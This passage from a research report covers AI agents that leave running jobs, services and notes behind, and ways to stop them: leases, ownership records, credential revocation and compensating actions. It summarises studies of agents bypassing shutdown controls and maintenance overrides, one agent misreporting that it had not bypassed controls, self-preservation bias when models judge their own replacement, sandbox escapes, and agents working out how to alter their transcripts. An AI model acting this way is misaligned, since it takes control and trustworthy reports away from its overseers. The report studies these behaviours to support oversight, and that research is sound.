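| Permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Make the rules vague | +4.8 |
| Tell the agent that somebody is watching | +1.0 |
| Make success critical | 0.0 |
| Add that nothing will carry over | −0.5 |
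| Make a permitted shortcut useless for the task | −7.6 |

Blocking the official route raised the rate from 4 runs in 210 to 37. The rate barely changed in response to the idea that nothing would carry over, which should have affected an agent that cared about persisting. The agents responded to whatever kept them from finishing the task.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also had AI models review the 86 cases. The review found that the agent took a shortcut to complete its task in 83 of them, and in 74 of those it had tried the official route first. Some agents undid their changes. In a follow-up experiment, Gemini 3 Flash switched on a maintenance override, finished its deployment and switched the override off. An agent that wanted a lasting change would have had no reason to do that, although undoing a change can also hide what the agent did. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, restored a shutdown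 schedule that it had deleted and then reported that it had avoided bypassing the controls.

In later tests, with far more ordinary prompts than Apollo's, Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in 168 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was recorded as taking two, but both appear to be scoring errors.

The benchmark's scorers inspect the files and settings that the agent leaves at the end of a session, but they don't measure how these artifacts influence what happens later. No future session opens the hidden note, and the study doesn't follow what happens on a machine whose shutdown control no longer works. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues list the lack of live users, long-running memory and irreversible consequences among the study's limitations.

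### Whether to keep or replace a system

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) measured self-preservation without asking models about it, since developers train models to deny such motives. They wrote 1,000 scenarios, each comparing the test scores of an AI system in use with those of a possible replacement. On average the replacement scored up to five percentage points higher. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the replacement. The scores were the same both times, so a consistent judge would give the same advice.

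The self-preservation rate is the share of the $N$ scenarios in which the advice changed in the model's own favour:

$$\mathrm{SPR} = \frac{\#\{i : \text{“keep” when in use, “replace” when the replacement}\}}{N}$$

Of the 23 models, 13 had a rate above 40%. The lowest rate was 3.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the highest was 77.7%, for a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning. The bias was strongest when the scores differed by less than two points. Models brought up switching costs that the scenario hadn't mentioned when they were in the first role, and dismissed those costs in the second.

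It is less clear that this reflects a wish to survive. Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge the scenarios as neutral outsiders. When the gap was small, gpt-oss-20b as a neutral judge mostly agreed with the system in use, so its advice in those cases was inconsistent because it oversold itself as the replacement. But the models with the highest rates departed from the neutral verdict mainly when they were defending their place.

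The rate also depended heavily on the prompt. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, it fell from 76.6% to 32.1% when the prompt told the model to accept replacement. For the reasoning version, it fell from 33.2% to 16.7% when the prompt described the successor as a fine-tuned version of the current system. The second drop fits Bostrom's suggestion that an agent may care less about one particular copy if something similar carries on, but the model could also have simply been playing a less threatening role.

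A low rate doesn't always indicate good judgement. In a test with real products and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with lower scores.

In this benchmark, the model only returns a recommendation, which nobody carries out, so no file or program remains after the session. The scenarios also don't specify whether the old system's work would continue without it. If a working artifact lowers an agent's stake in surviving, the rate should fall when the prompt adds that a script will keep doing most of the job. The same 1,000 scenarios could be used to test this.

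### Role-play, leading prompts and unclear instructions

A sceptic can explain most of these findings without assuming that the models have lasting goals. Apollo's prompts came close to ordering extreme behaviour, and the mercenary scenario resembles a thriller, so the model may have been continuing the story. In the replacement benchmark, the prompt assigns the model a role and the model argues for it. OpenAI's model had two conflicting instructions about where to post. The same objection applies to earlier experiments on resistance to shutdown. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis that traced much of the apparent sabotage to ambiguous instructions.

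The sceptical reading is less convincing where the instructions were clear and the setting was ordinary. In 69 of the 83 confirmed shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*, the agent had opened the relevant rules before it broke them. Models showed clear signs of suspecting a test in only 11 of the 1,680 runs and took no shortcut in 10 of those, though a model could suspect a test without writing that down. The agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face recognized that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

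Whether a model was role-playing also matters less for an artifact than for a statement. A working worm spreads even if the model wrote it in character, whereas an in-character claim to want to live has no consequences. The package that Claude Mythos 5 published during a misconfigured test ran on real machines, regardless of what the model believed about its situation. Similarly, a session that follows a progress file only out of deference does the same work as one that shares the writer's goal.

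This reply shows that such artifacts can be dangerous, but not that agents will try to make their influence last even when their task doesn't call for it, as the persistence argument predicts. In most of the cases from ordinary settings, the agent was trying to finish a task. The clearest cases of agents intending to make their influence last come from extreme scenarios or from prompts that gave them that goal.

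That pattern may partly reflect what people can notice. According to thezvi, models have so far escaped their sandboxes largely to report that they had finished, which gives them away, and an agent that got out for some other reason and kept quiet might never appear in the record. In 2025, Anthropic answered this concern by arguing that if Opus 4 were making subtle attempts at self-preservation, some would be only moderately subtle and so detectable. In dozens of hours of human review, it found only attempts that were obvious at a glance. This argument depends on the model being bad at concealment, as Opus 4 was, but a year later the agents on the message board were working out how to alter their own transcripts.

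## Stopping what an agent has left running

In the sales example, the nightly job and the web service keep running after the session ends, and would do so even if every copy of the agent's model were turned off. To stop them, somebody has to remove something they need, such as the trigger, the machine or the credentials. That person usually has to know that the job and the service exist.

### Shutdown that reaches what an agent builds

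Researchers recognized this problem before today's agents existed. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studied how to design an agent that cooperates when its programmers correct it or turn it off. One requirement is that the agent should have a reason to create other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands. Utility indifference, a promising proposal the paper examined, fails this requirement.

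In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. One function, $U_N$, scores the agent's normal goal, and another, $U_S$, rewards a safe shutdown. If the agent expects a higher score in one case than in the other, it has a reason to prevent the press or to cause it. Utility indifference removes the difference by adding a correction $f$ to the score after a press:

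$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

Here $a_1$ is the agent's first action. The agent now expects the same score whether or not somebody presses the button, so it won't sacrifice any of its normal goal to make a press more or less likely. After a press it still shuts down, because its second action can't change the correction.

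But the correction also compensates the agent for building things that nobody can stop. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a construction project. It could make the machinery halt when somebody presses the button, at a small cost in time. With invented scores, the choice looks like this:

| | With a stop function | Without one |
|---|---|---|
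| Normal score, if nobody presses | 9.9 | 10 |
| Shutdown score, if somebody presses | 0 | −100 |
| Correction | 9.9 | 110 |
| Total after a press | 9.9 | 10 |

Without a stop function, the machinery keeps running after someone presses the button. This loses the agent 100 points, but the correction grows by enough to cancel the loss. The agent expects 10 points without the stop function and 9.9 with it, so it leaves the function out. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so no matter how little it saved or how much damage the machinery did.

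Such an agent would turn itself off without resisting and leave the machinery running. The proposal adapts a technique by Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors. His own version avoids this failure, but it gives agents a reason to act as if they had false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles. Later variants aim for agents that prepare for a shutdown without trying to influence whether it happens.

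*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* describes how an agent that pursued only its normal goal until its shutdown button was pressed might create child agents that resist shutdown, or commit itself in advance in ways that make it harder to change course. A nightly job on a server that the agent can no longer reach is a commitment of this kind, although the job itself does not resist shutdown.

Soares and colleagues leave open how much effort an agent should put into keeping its creations stoppable. Unlimited effort would be bad, because the agent might use up valuable resources checking again and again that it could still shut down. It is also unclear what a shutdown should involve. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, letting go of the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but if it has to dismantle the building first, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or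 days. The sales company has a milder version of this problem. If it stops the web service immediately, the stock-ordering program loses its totals, but if it finds a replacement first, the service has to run for longer.

### Penalties that miss an agent's creations

Some designs penalize an agent for gaining power. If the penalty measures only what the agent itself could do, it can miss what the agent builds.

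A designer wants a warehouse robot to stay away from a fuse box. The designer measures the robot's power over the fuse box as $0.9^n$, where $n$ is the number of moves the robot needs to reach it, and penalizes any increase. The robot starts eight moves away, with a power of 0.43. Its shortest delivery route passes right beside the fuse box, where its power would be 0.9, so it would incur a penalty of 0.47. Instead, it builds a small cart that takes the short route, follows a fixed program and accepts no commands. The robot receives no penalty because it is still eight moves from the fuse box.

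If the robot could order the cart to the fuse box, the cart would count towards its power. The penalty is therefore lower for creations that their maker can't control, and that lack of control makes them harder to stop.

A penalty on changes to the world closes this loophole. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes one that compares the expected values of many variables with what they would have been if the agent had never been turned on. The penalty applies whether the agent or something it created caused the change. The removal test from earlier in the report also compares states of the world, so it would detect anything the cart did. But the test doesn't detect the ability to cause effects, so a forgotten program with an administrator's password scores zero as long as it does nothing, even if an outsider could start it.

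### Leases

A company doesn't have to solve the problem of an agent's incentives to stop a scheduled job. It can attach an end date to the job's right to run. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed this method for networks in which computers keep local copies of files from a central server. They define a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. It works as follows:

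1. A computer fetches a file and receives a lease on it for, say, ten seconds.
2. During those ten seconds, it can use its copy without asking the server.
3. If somebody wants to change the file, the server asks every leaseholder for approval.
4. If a leaseholder has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits until the lease expires and then makes the change.
5. A computer that wants to use its copy after the lease has expired has to renew the lease first.

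Step 4 makes leases useful for abandoned artifacts because the server can take back a right without having to reach the holder, whereas a command to stop works only if the holder receives it.

Short leases create more traffic, since every renewal takes a message to the server and a reply. If a computer reads a file $R$ times a second and the lease lasts $t$ seconds, one renewal covers $1+Rt$ reads on average. In the system that Gray and Cheriton measured, $R$ was 0.864, so a ten-second lease cut this traffic to about a tenth of what checking at every read would have produced. A longer lease could save only part of the remaining tenth, and would make everybody wait longer for a crashed computer's lease to expire.

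Some coding agents put a similar limit on scheduled work. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can have it repeat a prompt at intervals. According to *Claude Code Deep Dive* (2026), a blog post from March, these tasks expired after three days so that forgotten ones wouldn't run indefinitely. A task ran one last time before deleting itself, or ended sooner if the user closed the program. The limit has since risen to seven days, and according to Anthropic's documentation, resuming a session now restores most tasks that haven't expired.

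The limit doesn't cover everything that Claude Code can schedule. For work that has to continue after the session ends, the same documentation recommends cloud tasks, tasks in the desktop app or GitHub Actions. According to a related Anthropic page, cloud tasks run even when the user's computer is off, and an event on GitHub can also start them. An agent with command-line access to a server can also add a job to the server's own scheduler, as the agent in the sales example did. Ordinary schedulers set no end date.

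To put the nightly job on a lease, the company would need a scheduler that doesn't start any job whose end date has passed. An end date inside the script would be weaker, because a mistake in the script could disable it. Someone also has to decide whether to renew the lease. If a program renews it automatically, the job can run forever despite officially having an end date.

### Ownership records

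An ownership record ties an artifact to something that gives it a reason to exist, such as a project. When somebody deletes the owner, cleanup software deletes whatever depends on it. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, can remove dependents in this way. In the sales example, it could work like this:

1. The harness labels the nightly job and the web service with the name of the sales-report project.
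2. Two years later, the company replaces the report and deletes the project.
3. The cleanup software finds the two artifacts with that label and removes them.
4. It then removes anything that names either of them as its owner, such as the job's log files.

When an artifact's lifetime is tied to its owner's, nobody has to renew it, and a useful artifact keeps running as long as its owner exists. The choice of owner therefore matters a lot. If the session owns the job, the job disappears when the session ends, even though the company asked for totals that stay correct. If the finance department owns it, the job may run as long as the department exists.

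The method also needs complete records, and a job that the agent added from the command line may have no label. It can also fail when the records form a loop. Ding and colleagues point out that systems for tracking how stored items descend from one another assume there are no loops, though harmless ones can arise when agents delegate work to each other. If the nightly job names an hourly checking program as its owner, and the checking program names the nightly job, deleting the project removes neither.

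### Revoking credentials

If the company changes the database password, the nightly job fails at its next login, and so does any copy of the script on a forgotten machine. To revoke an artifact's access, someone has to know what access it has, but not where it is.

Revoking the password that an agent's job uses may also break other programs that share it, and it won't stop a service that relies only on public data. The job's trigger also stays in place, so the job will start working again if access is restored.

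Ding and colleagues describe several designs that make revocation more precise:

- In a design by Jin and colleagues, a broker keeps the keys and makes approved calls for the agent. The agent never holds a key, so it can't leave one in a settings file.
- Deochake and colleagues tie the authority of a descendant agent to regular signals from its parent. If the parent stops, the descendant's authority expires within a fixed time.
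- Parakhin limits the number of operations instead of the time in which they can happen, so the limit holds however fast the agent works.
- Zhu and colleagues check again, at the moment of a delayed action, whether the conditions under which somebody approved it still hold. If they don't, the software refuses the action.

The parent signal comes closest to stopping everything a session started when the session ends. It would also stop the nightly job the company wanted, unless the company first gave that job a new parent. A limit on operations could have stopped Mandiant's runaway accounting agent early in its loop, whereas a one-hour lease would have allowed every call. The check at the moment of action could have protected the sales totals after the currency changed, if someone had listed the currency as a condition.

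Ding and colleagues find little work on what should happen further down a chain of delegation when someone withdraws authority at the top. Even an agent with valid access can follow a bad note. Ding and colleagues point out that these designs control access but barely address the stored information that leads an agent to use it.

### Repairing what has already happened

Stopping a mistaken job prevents further damage but leaves a month of wrong totals in place. The company can restore the old figures if it has a backup. It can't unsend a report or cancel an order that a supplier has already delivered, so for these it needs compensating actions, which make up for an effect without erasing it.

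Database designers have a pattern for this called a saga. They divide a long process into steps and pair each step with a compensating action. If something goes wrong, the software carries out the compensations in reverse order. Suppose the company's systems correct a total, send the managers a report and order stock on the basis of the new figure. If the correction turns out to be wrong, the saga would:

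1. cancel the stock order or arrange to return the goods;
2. send the managers a corrected report;
3. restore the total from a saved copy.

SagaLLM, a system by Chang and Geng, applies the pattern to groups of AI agents that plan together. According to Ding and colleagues, it adds saved checkpoints and separate agents that check the work.

Each compensation depends on a record of what the original step did. The nightly job in the example overwrites the old totals, so step 3 is possible only if something else saved them. The supplier may also refuse to take the goods back, and a manager may already have made a decision based on the first report.

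Recovery can also cause new damage. If a company restores an agent to a checkpoint from just before a payment, the agent may write a slightly different request the second time. The bank's software then treats it as a new request, and the company pays twice. To prevent this, the system has to record each irreversible action and its result, and give the restored agent that result instead of repeating the action.

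Few studies of agents address recovery. Of the 435 works in the survey by Ding and colleagues, 127 deal with updating stored state, 88 with auditing it, 66 with forgetting it and only 27, or 6%, with any form of rollback. Rollback's share was zero before 2025 and 9.5% among works from 2026. Ding and colleagues found no work that reports how often recovery succeeds after stored state has become corrupted, or what resources it takes.

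Even the figure of 27 overstates how common recovery is for operative artifacts, because it combines reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished process, and undoing an effect on the outside world. Undoing an outside effect is the rarest of the three, and it is what the company needs after a wrong payment or order. However, the figure describes research rather than practice. Companies have backups and version control even when papers on agents don't mention them.

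The shortage of work on governing stored state doesn't seem to be simply a result of not looking for it. Ding and colleagues ran fifteen rounds of searches aimed at rollback, permissions, deletion and related subjects. The searches more than quadrupled the collection, but raised the share of that work only from about a sixth to a third.

### What each method reaches

The table applies the four methods to the sales example, with separate rows for an open and a merged pull request.

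| Artifact | Lease expires | Company deletes the owner | Company changes the database password | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file | Removes the file but not copies | Removes the file if it has a label | No effect | Correct what readers did because of it |
| Plan | Closes the entry in the tracker | Closes the entry | No effect | Reverse any mistaken repairs |
| Open pull request | Closes the request | Closes the request | Usually no effect | Repair anything the automated checks changed |
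| Merged pull request | No effect | No effect | May break the whole program | Merge another change that reverses it |
| Nightly job | Stops it | Stops it if it has a label | It starts each night and fails | Restore the overwritten totals |
| Web service | Stops it, and programs that use it fail | The same, if it has a label | It returns errors or old totals | Correct orders based on wrong totals |

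Leases and ownership records work best on artifacts that are still separate from the company's other systems. The merged change is now part of the program, so somebody has to edit the program again to remove it. The web service is also becoming harder to stop on its own as more programs come to depend on it.

### Why deleting a note is different

Removing the nightly job from the schedule stops all its future corrections, and the company can check the next morning that it didn't run. Deleting the notes file gives much less assurance, because another session may have summarized the notes, copied a line into an auto-loaded file or turned a piece of advice into a script. A search index may also hold its own version of the text.

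Ding and colleagues describe deletion as a cascade that has to reach logs, summaries, cached prompts, shared memories and learned procedures. Many systems delete from only one place, or just make old entries less likely to be retrieved. Ding and colleagues cite work by Shah and colleagues in which supposedly forgotten information was recovered by asking for it under another name or through several linked facts.

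A design by Zhao and colleagues goes further: when somebody deletes a source, the system withdraws everything derived from it and restores only what passes a new check. This requires a record of what came from what, which summarizing often destroys. If a session condensed ten notes into one paragraph, nobody may be able to tell which sentence came from the deleted note. A permanent history of every change would help trace the sentence, but it would also preserve the text that somebody wanted to delete.

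Proving that a note's influence has ended is also harder than proving that the influence exists. Chen and colleagues point out that one successful path is enough to demonstrate an attack through stored text, but recovery must address every relevant place where the text could become active again. They found little evidence on repairing items derived from stored ones, or on whether a repair lasts once the agent resumes learning from experience.

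Deleting an artifact does not reverse decisions that people have already made because of it. If the notes persuaded a manager to stop counting refunds, the new policy remains after every copy of the notes is gone. The job's past effects remain too, but the company can find most of them by checking the totals the job changed. The notes' effects can be harder to trace, because the manager may not remember where she got the idea.

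### Letting users forbid an agent to stay

All these methods leave it to a company or a programmer to decide how long an artifact may last. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, propose that users should be able to decide for themselves whether an agent stays after its task. They treat this as a matter of privacy because they regard privacy as a protection of personal autonomy, which includes freedom from the lasting presence of AI agents. Their persistence preference has three levels:

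- **No presence after the task.** When the task is complete, the software removes the agent's access, integrations, scheduled jobs and entry points. The user has to start or install the agent again for it to do anything more.
- **No unprompted activity.** The agent may remain available, but it may not start tasks, monitor the user's surroundings, run scheduled work or send reminders unless the user asks.
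- **No expansion.** The agent may remain and act on its own within its original task, but it may not enter new applications or devices, take on new roles or gain new access.

Each level includes the restrictions of the ones below it. A user who forbids any presence after the task therefore also forbids unprompted activity and expansion.

Kochar and colleagues built eight prototypes to see whether software could enforce parts of their scheme. In one, a user signs up for an assistant that can read files and search the web. Six months later, the platform adds a tool for sending e-mail and another that tracks behaviour in the background. A check keeps both new tools off until the user approves them; without it, they are available immediately. This prototype tests the restrictions on unprompted activity and expansion, but it doesn't find or remove jobs that an agent has already created.

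The strictest level is hard to apply to the sales example because it is unclear when the task is complete. The company asked for totals that stay correct. If the task ended with the first correct report, the software should remove the nightly job. If the task lasts as long as the company wants correct totals, the preference never takes effect. A user could settle this by including an end date in the request, which would turn the preference into a lease.

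The middle level also has a gap, because it allows unprompted activity that is necessary for the agent's persistence. That exception is reasonable for routine maintenance, but an agent that is allowed to stay could use it to renew its own registration every night.

### The cost of strict expiry

A lease ends useful artifacts as well as forgotten ones. Suppose a person has to renew the nightly job at the end of each lease and forgets 2% of the time. If nobody renews the job once the company no longer needs it, it runs for another half a lease on average.

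| Length of lease | Renewals in a year | Chance that a job the company wants runs all year | Average unwanted nights at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 121 | 9% | 1.5 |
| 7 days | 52 | 35% | 3.5 |
| 30 days | 12 | 78% | 15 |
| 90 days | 4 | 92% | 45 |

A limit of three or seven days suits a task such as checking whether a program has finished building. It works badly for a job that keeps a company's accounts, because someone would probably forget a renewal within the year and the job would stop. People who have to approve fifty renewals a year may also stop reading the requests.

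Gray and Cheriton could use leases of a few seconds because a computer renewed each one automatically when it next needed the file. The company could similarly extend the web service's lease whenever another program sends it a request. This would protect a service that is in use, though the program sending the requests might itself be forgotten. It wouldn't work for the nightly job, which receives no requests and whose own runs are not evidence that anyone wants it.

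Letting a lease lapse by mistake can do more harm with the nightly job than with the web service, because people take much longer to notice that the job has stopped. The company should therefore send a warning before the job's lease ends, and mark later reports as uncorrected if nobody responds.

The company could also suspend an expired job for a few months before deleting it, so that if someone forgets to renew the job, it can simply be switched back on. Whoever restarts it needs to check its rule first, because the rule may no longer fit the business and the job could then overwrite correct totals.
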